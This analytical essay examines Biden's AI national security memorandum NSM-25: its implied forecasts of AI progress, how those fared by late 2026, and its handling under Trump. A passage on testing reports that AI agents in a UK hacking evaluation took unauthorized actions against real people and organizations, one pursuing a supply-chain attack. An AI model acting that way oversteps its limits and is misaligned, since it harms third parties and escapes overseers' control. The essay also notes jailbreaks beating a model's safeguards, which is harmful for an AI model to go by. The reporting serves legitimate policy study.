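Biden also told eight agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, which could include interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs (3.3(h)(i)). His definition of AI safety covers harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models" (7(a)(i)). Such research was useful for 2024 models, but it would matter much more for stronger ones.

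Preparation is weaker evidence of a forecast than it seems, because preparing for a danger can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely. Suppose a test costs $2 million and would prevent a $1 billion disaster if the dangerous ability existed. The test is worth buying if the chance of that is above 0.2%, so an official who orders it may think the danger is probable or may put the chance at only 1%.

Large gains could also fall well short of transformative AI. A model might learn to break into computer networks on its own years before any AI changed the economy as much as steam power did. Gregory Allen of CSIS later described the memorandum as wrestling with AGI, but neither Withers nor Gavoor attributed a forecast of AGI to it.

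### The case that it avoided a forecast

The evidence that the memorandum was cautious about how near transformative AI was is mostly in its wording. It uses "may", gives no timescale, and defines frontier AI relative to the current state of the field. Most of its orders would also have been worth following whether AI progress sped up or slowed down.

The drafters had practical reasons to be vague. CSIS identified four main audiences for the memorandum: federal agencies, AI companies, allies, and adversaries. A bold forecast might have helped motivate the agencies, but it would also have shown Chinese and Russian analysts what the US government believed. If the forecast had proved wrong, agencies that disliked the memorandum's orders would have had an excuse to ignore them.

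People who already worried about extremely powerful AI had every reason to notice an official hint that it was close, so their reactions are useful evidence. In *AI #88*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, judged the memorandum to be mostly a "nothingburger". Mowshowitz welcomed one thing, the order to test whether models could develop other models, which he interpreted as a test for self-improvement. But the testing was voluntary, and he wondered what the government would do if Meta refused. The order on guidance for developers seemed too narrow to him, and the section on international cooperation did not mention catastrophic or existential dangers, which he thought needed cooperation most.

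Mowshowitz expected something very different, writing in the same post that if AI was not a huge deal within 20 years, then presumably people had banned it or civilization had collapsed for some other reason.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) was more favorable. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from technology, and its policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry called the memorandum "a critical step" toward acknowledging the risks of unchecked AI development. Chaudhry warned against a purely competitive approach and asked for compulsory safety requirements, but did not attribute any view on AGI or its timing to Biden. The omission proves little because the press statement was short, but it would have been strange to leave this out if the president had just announced that transformative AI was coming.

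The cautious reading has a weakness too, because "may continue" is compatible with transformative AI by 2028. Officials who expected such AI might also have hedged in a public document, and Sullivan later recalled taking the possibility very seriously while in office.

### The case that it was about adoption

On the third reading, the memorandum's argument hardly depends on a forecast of AI progress. American companies had built powerful AI that American security agencies were barely using, and a rival that adopted AI faster could gain an advantage even if the technology never improved again.

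Miller and Lennett (2024) reported in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* that the administration said the memorandum was meant to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI". An official quoted by The Record wanted "rapid adoption" alongside experiments.

Several outside experts read the memorandum as focused on AI adoption, competition, or both. Hanna Dohmen of CSET wrote that it largely concerned how the government would adopt and use AI, with competition with China in the background. In the CNAS commentary, Paul Scharre wrote that much of it was about the risk of falling behind and the need for faster adoption. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, emphasized the competition and thought the administration was taking the threat of losing it seriously. Justin Hendrix, the editor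 of Tech Policy Press, was more critical, telling Just Security that behind the many references to rights and democratic values, the underlying purpose was to prepare bureaucracies to build AI into every part of military, intelligence and police work.

Gavoor's comments also support this reading. He called procurement the "sleeper" in the memorandum, the change that people would underestimate. He thought the technology already existed but lacked applications.

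The procurement orders set a slow timetable. A working group had 210 days to send recommendations to the council that oversees federal purchasing rules, and the council then only had to "consider proposing" amendments (4.1(e)). CSIS noted that agencies had struggled for years with the same hiring and contracting obstacles, and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS expected reform to need a sustained push from the top "over many years". This timetable would have been a poor choice if Biden had been confident that AI would transform the world by 2027. The aim outlasted his presidency, since NSPM-11 also orders faster adoption of frontier AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

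But adoption and forecasting are harder to separate than this reading suggests, because more ambitious uses of AI depend more on further progress. Gavoor compared two uses. A model that predicts a hurricane's path 5% more accurately than the best existing one is valuable immediately. Software that helps to defend an aircraft carrier group has to identify targets up to 300 miles away without mistaking an airliner for a threat, and the Navy would need much more reliable AI before it trusted such software. Withers noted more generally that security agencies have an "understandably low tolerance" for current models' shortcomings.

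In Just Security, Bill Drexel thought the memorandum concentrated heavily on frontier models despite "uncertain returns" for defense, an approach that some critics attributed to hype, and did little for other kinds of military AI. This objection would be very strong if agencies could never expect better models than those of 2024. Biden was therefore relying to some extent on a forecast that models would improve, even if he did not spell it out. The reviewers in DFRLab's markup also worried about overdependence on AI and asked for clearer guidelines on human oversight, but the forecast was not among their main concerns.

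Reading the memorandum as being about the adoption of AI also overlooks much of section 3. Its provisions on chips, foreign talent, counterespionage and safety tests all concern the AI that companies would build next. Igor Mikolic-Torreira of CSET listed faster development of cutting-edge AI as the first of the memorandum's three purposes.

### Four tests of the text

A policy document can imply a timeline without stating one. Four features would be good evidence that it does:

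| Feature | What would have counted | What the public text contains |
|---|---|---|
| A date | An order to be ready for a particular ability by, say, 2028 | Deadlines for officials' tasks |
| A probability | "Likely", or a percentage, attached to a level of capability | "May", attached to progress in general |
| A threshold that triggers action | A test result that obliges the government to respond | An official's judgment that a model could seriously harm public safety, followed by a message to its developer |
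| Spending that only fast progress would justify | A large sum for computing or power | No sum |

The memorandum fails all four, but the failures are not equally informative.

Subsection 3.1(e)(v) tells four departments and the intelligence agencies to "use existing authorities" to invest in AI and encourage private investment, and to assess whether they need new powers to do so. It sets no amount or deadline. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the Lawfare podcast, thought that staying at the frontier would cost trillions of dollars and that the memorandum perhaps did not fully express this. Gavoor agreed that it would cost trillions, spread over ten years or so. But a president cannot appropriate money by memorandum, and CSIS pointed out that the White House could do little to fund a huge infrastructure program without Congress. The memorandum would therefore probably not have named a sum even if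 Biden had expected transformative AI in 2027.

The memorandum's public text sets no capability threshold that would trigger an urgent response. Biden could have set one without additional funding or a new law, for example by ordering the National Security Council to meet within a week if a model passed a particular test of autonomous hacking or AI research. An administration that thought such a result likely within two or three years would have had a good reason to include that order, so its absence suggests that the administration did not expect one that soon.

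The lack of a date or a probability reveals little about what officials privately believed, since governments rarely publish either. If 10% of administrations that expected transformative AI soon would publish a date for it, and 1% of other administrations would, then a reader who starts with a 50% probability that officials expected it soon should lower that only to about 48% after finding no date. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result. The tests are much better at establishing what the memorandum implied than what its drafters thought.

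### Two meanings of "transform"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "transform". Biden wrote that the government had to consider how AI "could transform the national security mission" (1(d)), and later called for "significant internal transformation" (4(a)). In context, both phrases are about how soldiers, analysts and officials do their jobs, though a reader who follows AI forecasting may take them as references to transformative AI.

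The commentators mostly used "transformative" and related words in the same limited way. In Just Security, Brianna Rosen summarized one of the memorandum's aims as using AI to transform military and intelligence operations. CSIS described the memorandum as a strategy for a "transformative technology", and noted that Sullivan had compared AI to nuclear and space technology in his speech. Gavoor thought it would be "quite transformational" if agencies shared frontier systems with one another. His list of earlier transformative technologies included rocketry, stealth and submarines. Submarines transformed naval warfare but had nothing like the industrial revolution's effect on the economy.

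Either kind of transformation could happen without the other. By 2027, an intelligence agency could be using one general model for most of its translation and report sorting, and have moved half its analysts to other work. That would transform its mission, but the wider economy might have hardly changed. Transformative AI could also arrive and double the growth rate of the whole economy while the same agency, still waiting for security approval to install it, worked much as it did in 2024.

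The two meanings overlap in one place, the balance of power. Transformative AI includes AI that drastically changes that balance, and an army with far better AI than its rivals might do so without an economic revolution. Biden came closest to this idea when he recalled that American security institutions had pioneered radar and nuclear propulsion to gain "a decisive edge" (1(b)). He was milder about AI itself, warning that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" (1(f)).

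The word "urgently" causes similar confusion. In Biden's sentence it describes how the government must think about "this current AI paradigm", not how fast the transformation will happen. Officials can urgently consider something that will take twenty years. Hendrix read the sentence as a possible admission that the government now relied on a handful of companies, rather than as a forecast.

Drexel thought Biden was too keen on frontier models, while Mowshowitz thought Biden said almost nothing about the dangers of extremely powerful ones. These criticisms don't contradict each other once the meanings are separated, and both are fair. Biden was counting on frontier models to change how agencies worked, and his public text hardly mentioned AI that humans might lose control of.

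The adoption reading therefore fits the public text best, provided that it includes a modest forecast. Biden wanted agencies to start using frontier AI at once, and he assumed enough further progress to make the frontier worth pursuing and its dangers worth testing for. These aims made sense even if transformative AI was not near.

### What the classified annex could change

The public text need not include everything the drafters believed. In June 2024, Maher Bitar of the National Security Council staff said that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once" but that a portion would remain classified, according to CSIS. Gavoor had not seen the classified document but understood that it related to export controls. That would fit the one subject Biden disclosed, countering adversaries' use of AI, because a country with fewer advanced chips can do less with AI. But it would not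 reveal much about timing, because export controls on chips can make sense whether transformative AI is five years away or twenty-five.

The annex would be much more revealing if it estimated when China could automate major cyberattacks, or ordered a response once a model reached some level of ability. It would then pass tests that the public text fails, and Biden's cautious "may" would look like discretion rather than uncertainty. The public text would still imply no more than it does now, but agencies with access to the annex would have been working from a different forecast than everyone else.

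There is some reason to doubt that the annex contained a full plan for transformative AI. Buchanan later said that the administration had produced only the beginnings of an answer to how AI should change the organization of intelligence work. A government that had secretly made such a plan would presumably have got further on that question. But the annex may have covered foreign countries' AI in detail and included very little about reorganizing American agencies.

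## How have its assumptions about AI progress held up?

Biden wrote that AI "may" become much more powerful and general-purpose, and by December 2026 it had. The drivers of progress he named continued, although the one about training data no longer describes very well how developers improve their models. His assumption about compute has a mixed record. Models had also gained several of the dangerous abilities on his testing list, and their hacking ability had grown faster than professional testers expected.

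### The four drivers after October 2024

*Algorithmic improvements* appear to have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, though the estimates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found in December 2025 that it had been falling about sixfold a year. If that rate held for the two years after the signing, the compute needed fell 36-fold, and a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in October 2024 would have taken fewer than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in October 2026.

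Ho and colleagues got this estimate by scoring models on a single capability scale. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with its own fixed training recipe, ten times the compute raised a model's score by about 0.39 points on average. At the frontier, better methods raised scores by about 0.30 points a year with compute held constant. Matching that yearly gain through compute alone would take about six times as much compute (10<sup>0.30/0.39</sup>).

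The Llama figure is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly reduction and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no reduction to 50-fold. Over two years, that range compounds to between no reduction and 2,500-fold. A LessWrong forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argued for a much higher rate for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. Its data left out proprietary models without good compute estimates, but its author expected this to make the result too low.

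Even the central estimate is well above what experts were using soon after the signing. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gave threefold a year, or roughly 27-fold by the end of 2026. Growth of sixfold a year would come to 216-fold over three years.

*Hardware* improved much more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the number of calculations a dollar buys grows about 30% a year. This is a general rate from before mid-2025, not a measurement of the whole period since the memorandum was signed. At that rate, a complete halt in hardware improvement would have hurt developers far less than a halt in spending.

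*Investment* grew enormously. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Capital spending by the big cloud companies grew more slowly, from a much larger base. It had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to a February 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| Input | Estimated growth per year | Over two years at that rate |
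|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | 36× |
| Calculations per dollar | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 16× |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 9× |

Spending is still the driver that could decline most suddenly, but the leading developers have some protection against a slowdown in the wider industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably used less than half. These companies could therefore keep increasing their computing power for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips, even if the world stopped building more.

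*Larger training data sets* are the hardest driver to check, because developers changed how they use data. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses huge collections of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems such as coding tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The model generates some of its own training material this way, so the size of the original text collection matters less.

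Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that help to separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The index scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps mean little, but o3's 12-point lead despite its higher loss is hard to explain without reinforcement learning.

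Pretraining still matters, however. Radar Digital also reported an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Improvement in capability scores sped up far less, and researchers disagree about why.

Reinforcement learning could count as an algorithmic improvement, as new data, or as both. Biden's categories already overlapped. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that what researchers call algorithmic progress usually includes gains from better data. A reader who used his list to predict where the next gains would come from would have looked for larger data sets and missed reinforcement learning, the most important change in training since the memorandum was signed.

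### Does progress still depend on compute?

The technical claim Biden relied on most was that the current paradigm "depends heavily on computational resources" (3.1(d)). Kaplan's article complicates this claim by reporting that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, including some that were the most capable in the field. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said many were far below that level.

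Biden's October 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, which was meant to cover the next generation of models. Three years later, a company could lead the field without crossing it. NSM-25 instead defined frontier models by their performance, which was a better choice.

Compute is still important, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company that spends $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months, while keeping most of its training runs below a 2023 threshold, must be using much of that capacity for something else. It is probably running experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and running models for customers. The count of operations used to train a single model doesn't include either of these uses.

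The reasoning models that followed o1-preview also made the compute used after training more important. In a 2026 study, Britain's AI Security Institute raised the usual limits on how much compute an AI agent could use during a test. This changed how capable the agents looked, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast frontier AI seemed to be improving. A tester who allows too little compute can therefore underestimate a dangerous model. Biden's orders to test models did not mention this problem.

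The premise has held up if "computational resources" means all the computing a company uses, but much less well if it means the size of the largest training run. The difference matters for Biden's policy, which relied on the premise and aimed to stay ahead by having the best chips and the largest facilities. Efficient training makes it cheaper for others to follow. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese developers, are leading open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their weights. Britain's AI Security Institute found that they performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An American lead in compute had not prevented the gap from narrowing, though it might have narrowed faster without that lead.

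### The abilities on the testing list

The clearest change is in hacking. In late 2024, o1 solved 45% of the AI Safety Institute's 40 practice challenges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026. By then the institute needed harder tests.

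Zero Energy, the UK's hardest cyber test, is a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

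The result is limited because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

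Professional forecasts of AI hacking ability have repeatedly been too low. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but three months later it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

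By the autumn of 2026, testers had examples of autonomous malicious behavior, in which models acted without being asked. During a routine hacking evaluation at Britain's AI Security Institute, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. In separate simulations, GPT-6 Astra did this more often than OpenAI's previous models. Biden was right to order tests for autonomy, but the guidance that the American institute drafted under the memorandum dealt only with deliberate misuse by people, not with models acting on their own.

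Biology is harder to judge, partly because no responsible tester can check a model's skill by having it make a weapon. Chatbots are also only part of the danger, since specialized models can design proteins and similar molecules. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool offers less protection. The institute also found that removing dangerous material from the training data made open-weight protein models safer, but further training might undo this. These studies support the memorandum's concern about modified models, though they do not establish how much closer an amateur is to a biological weapon than in 2024.

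AI's contribution to AI research has grown the most in importance. From August to October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to a summary by the website Globaia. The evaluators would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. On those figures, Anthropic's pace would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one without AI's help.

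Outsiders cannot check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations. The speedup came mainly from AI helping human researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

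Biden's memorandum identified early that AI might "automate development and deployment" of dangerous models, but treated this ability only as a hazard. If METR is roughly right, AI itself contributed more to the recent acceleration at Anthropic than growth in compute did, and a list of what drives AI progress written in 2026 would have to include it.

### How quickly tests go out of date

The public benchmarks on which the memorandum's definition of a frontier model depends wore out very quickly. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was among the most widely quoted when Biden signed. Understanding AI traced its history:

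| Year | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |

About 6.5% of the questions in the MMLU benchmark contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. That left room for fewer than five points of improvement after GPT-4o. An official who had relied on MMLU in October 2024 to decide which models were near the frontier would have found dozens of models with similar scores within a year or so, and AI companies then stopped reporting the scores.

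Newer tests have not lasted much longer. *My picture of the present in AI* describes METR's best-known measure, which rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, as mostly saturated. The Zero Energy test held up even less well. The first OpenAI models to solve it did so as soon as the institute tried them, although Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

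The memorandum ordered new benchmarks (3.3(e)(iii)) but did not require anyone to replace them. Five months of work on a test that stays useful for less than a day suggests that it should have required regular replacements. The definition's allowance for "similar assessments" has probably become more useful than the benchmarks it was meant to supplement.

High scores can also make models look more capable than they are. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its capability index. The models were more "general-purpose" than those of 2024, but someone who had only seen the index would have expected them to do better at ordinary work.

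### Which end of Sullivan's spectrum?

Events so far strongly favor the experts who had told Sullivan to expect exponential improvement over those who expected a plateau.

Ho and colleagues took the trend in the best models' capability up to September 2024, the month before the memorandum, and extended it in a straight line. This would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model in their data that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so a forecaster who knew only the old trend would have predicted the result nearly correctly but missed its cause. Their method also detected the acceleration of April 2024, but it falsely detected one in 38% of simulations that had none. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which uses different evidence, supports a similar conclusion.

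AI progress showed no sign of a plateau at the end of 2026 either. Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

The fast group also expected capabilities to build on themselves, but the evidence for this is only partial. AI speeds up AI research, but people still direct the important parts of it. Leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", according to a joint statement published on the website of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. Companies have an interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, but the signatories also argued for having the option to slow down, which would be a strange request if they only wanted to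 impress investors. Sullivan's timeline of "well within this decade" leaves about three more years for that part of the prediction to come true.

Those who expected AI capabilities to plateau were wrong, but they were less wrong to think that the important work was applying existing models. Epoch AI's office test suggests that much of this work remains, and better models have added to it.

### Can "may continue" be scored?

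Forecasters often grade a prediction with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

*score = (probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better. Biden gave no probabilities, but his wording can be roughly converted into them using the most common answers in Wark's survey.

| Wording | Probability | Score if AI kept improving | Score if it stopped |
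|---|---|---|---|
| "may continue" | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "is likely to continue" | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| "will almost certainly continue" | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If "may continue" means even odds, it gets the same score whether progress continues or halts completely, so two years of rapid progress cannot vindicate it. Biden probably meant more than even odds, since he had just written that the drivers "show little sign of abating", but a reader who assumes a higher probability is supplying the forecast.

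Other statements from the time can be checked against what happened. The White House fact sheet predicted "significant implications" for national security "in the near future". There is no agreed test for "significant", but most people would probably apply the word to a model that can break into a hardened network for $168. The prediction was therefore right, though it could have turned out wrong. The 27-fold figure in the *International AI Safety Report* was more specific and so more likely to be wrong. If the central estimate of Ho and colleagues is correct and the rate held, the figure was too low by a factor of eight. That is a large error, but forecasters can use it to see which way to adjust.

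The drivers clause falls in between. It was accurate as a description of October 2024. As a forecast for the next two years, it did well on algorithms and investment, and there is no sign that it was wrong about hardware. Its claim about data is hard to grade, for the reasons above.

The list of dangerous abilities to test for in subsection 3.3(e)(i) may be the best forecast in NSM-25, although Biden did not present it as one. Two years later, models had made large, measurable gains in hacking and AI development, and testers had recorded unauthorized attacks by AI agents. The list would have been a better guide than subsection 1(e) for an official preparing for 2026.

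## What happened to the memorandum from January 2025 to June 2026?

On the day he took office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the order behind NSM-25. He left the memorandum itself in force for more than sixteen months, until 5 June 2026, seven weeks after the last of its initial deadlines. During that time the government kept testing new models, while Trump's policies on energy and immigration moved away from what Biden had wanted.

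### Three reviews, but no early rescission

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The list includes Executive Order 14110, at subsection 2(ggg), but not NSM-25 or any other numbered national security memorandum.

The same order started two reviews that covered NSM-25. Subsection 3(b) required the directors of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to examine everything the government had done under the revoked orders. Subsection 3(c) required the national security adviser to examine every national security memorandum from Biden's term for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values", and to recommend by 6 March which to rescind.

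Trump ordered a third review on 23 January, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It covered all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Executive Order 14110. NSM-25 was an obvious candidate, because Biden had opened it by stating that it "fulfills the directive" in section 4.8 of that order. In April 2025, Joshua Geltzer, who had been the legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, said in Just Security's podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* that the review "presumably" included the memorandum, and that outsiders would have to wait and see.

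The third review could not end the memorandum by itself, because only Trump could withdraw it. Subsection 5(a) directed agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind "agency actions" that conflicted with Trump's AI policy. They could withdraw guidance they had written under NSM-25, but not NSM-25 itself, because a president's memorandum is not an agency action.

On 14 March 2025, eight days after the national security adviser's recommendations were due, Trump's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* revoked 18 more of Biden's actions. Those included two national security memoranda, NSM-3 on the foreign policy workforce and NSM-18 on arms sales, but not NSM-25, the AI memorandum.

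None of these orders explains why. One practical reason is that rescinding NSM-25 without a replacement would have ended the governance framework too, and the rules for civilian agencies did not cover national security systems. Similarly, under Trump, at least one other Biden memorandum, NSM-8 on the cybersecurity of national security systems, stayed in force until a new directive on the same subject replaced it, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*.

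Agencies may not have obeyed NSM-25 even though it remained legally in force. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, a forecast on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Shaw (2025) pointed out that a president can informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum before formally changing it. NSM-25 had also become awkward to apply because it took some definitions, such as that of a dual-use foundation model, from an order that Trump had publicly rejected.

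### Thirty deadlines

Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory assignments in the memorandum. Thirty of those in the public text had a deadline that ran from the date of signing, and 28 of the 30 fell due under Trump:

| Period | Tasks falling due | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Signing to 19 January 2025 | 2 | Working group on buying AI (23 November); coordination group of chief AI officers (8 December) |
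| 20 January to 22 April 2025 | 19 | Meeting on visa processing (22 January); tests of two frontier models (22 April) |
| 23 April to 21 July 2025 | 7 | Roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests (22 May); first progress reports (21 July) |
| 22 July 2025 to 5 June 2026 | 2 | Joint report on shared AI systems (24 October 2025); guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research (17 April 2026) |

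Ten of the memorandum's tasks were due on 22 April 2025. By then the new administration had been in office for three months and was reviewing whether to keep the memorandum, which gave agencies little incentive to work quickly.

The US Agency for International Development was one of the seven bodies that owed the president a progress report. The administration was closing the agency, which stopped running foreign aid programs on 1 July 2025, twenty days before its report was due.

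The rescission ended only the memorandum's recurring tasks, such as the annual reports that Biden had wanted until about 2030. The second round of those reports would have been due in July 2026. The last deadline for a one-time task had already passed, on 17 April 2026.

### What agencies did

The best-documented work is the AI Safety Institute's testing. The memorandum asked AISI to test two frontier models before their release. AISI had published results for two by the end of 2024, but only OpenAI's o1 clearly counts, because AISI had finished testing the other, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before Biden signed the memorandum. NIST published the Sonnet results on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and its test results were published on 18 December. AISI may still have complied fully, since the memorandum required it only to "pursue" the tests.

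The o1 tests covered hacking, biology and AI development, which were most of the subjects on Biden's list. NIST reported no separate test of whether the model would "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". It also called the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. The version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools. They adapted their setup to help it, but a better-prepared version might have scored higher on many tests.

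AISI also tried to defeat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most cases. The summary of the o1 tests has no equivalent section, even though the memorandum required AISI to issue guidance on testing safeguards.

Cooperation between agencies seems to have increased soon after the signing. AISI announced its joint testing task force, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, on 20 November 2024. When NIST published the o1 results four weeks later, it credited experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with helping on hacking, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping on biology. NIST mentioned no help from other American agencies in its account of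 the earlier Claude tests. The agencies may have planned the help with o1 before Biden signed the memorandum, so the memorandum did not necessarily cause the increase.

Anthropic has said that the National Nuclear Security Administration began classified testing of its models for nuclear risks in April 2024, six months before the memorandum was signed. It is much harder to judge whether the NSA and the Energy Department met their February 2025 deadlines for new testing capabilities, because the most informative results would be secret.

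We also can't easily tell how far departments got with their own rules for AI in national security systems, which were due on 22 April 2025. The memorandum required them to publish this guidance only "to the extent feasible and appropriate" and allowed classified annexes (4.2(g)(i)), so a department could comply without publishing anything. The progress reports might show how far departments got, but the memorandum required agencies only to send them to the president, not to release them.

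On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden followed up the memorandum's instruction to speed up permits for data centers and power supplies by signing Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure. According to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 in an order that also aimed to speed up the building of data centers.

The military and intelligence agencies adopted frontier models during this period, which was the memorandum's central aim. Anthropic's Claude became the first commercial large language model authorized for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. By February 2026, the military had reportedly used it to plan combat operations. The memorandum may have contributed little to this adoption, because agencies had strong reasons to want such models anyway and the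 Trump administration was pressing them to move faster.

### From AISI to CAISI

AISI did not depend on Biden's executive order. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Commerce Department had created the institute under its existing powers, so staff could keep working unless Trump told the department to change course. The group also expected the new administration to scrutinize the institute closely, because the order that had justified its work was gone.

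On 3 June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented this as a break with Biden's approach, which he associated with censorship and regulation, but much of the institute's job stayed the same. CAISI remained the industry's main contact in the government for testing, companies still took part voluntarily, and its unclassified tests would still cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

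The differences were in secondary parts of the mission. NSM-25 had also directed the institute to test for "system autonomy" and, where appropriate, for risks to civil rights such as discrimination (3.3(c)). Lutnick's announcement mentioned neither, but it added an assignment to examine foreign AI systems for security flaws and hostile influence. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Leaving out autonomy looks more serious than leaving out civil rights, given the unauthorized attacks by AI agents that testers recorded the following year. But Lutnick's list of risks was not exhaustive, so CAISI could still test for autonomy.

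Trump's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and hacking. It also recommended that the government recruit leading AI researchers for this work. The division of labor and the reasoning were close to those in subsection 3.3 of NSM-25, since the plan warned that the most powerful models might pose new security risks in the near future. Agencies therefore had both a Trump policy and a Biden memorandum that called for testing frontier models, but the plan only made recommendations, while the memorandum was still a binding order.

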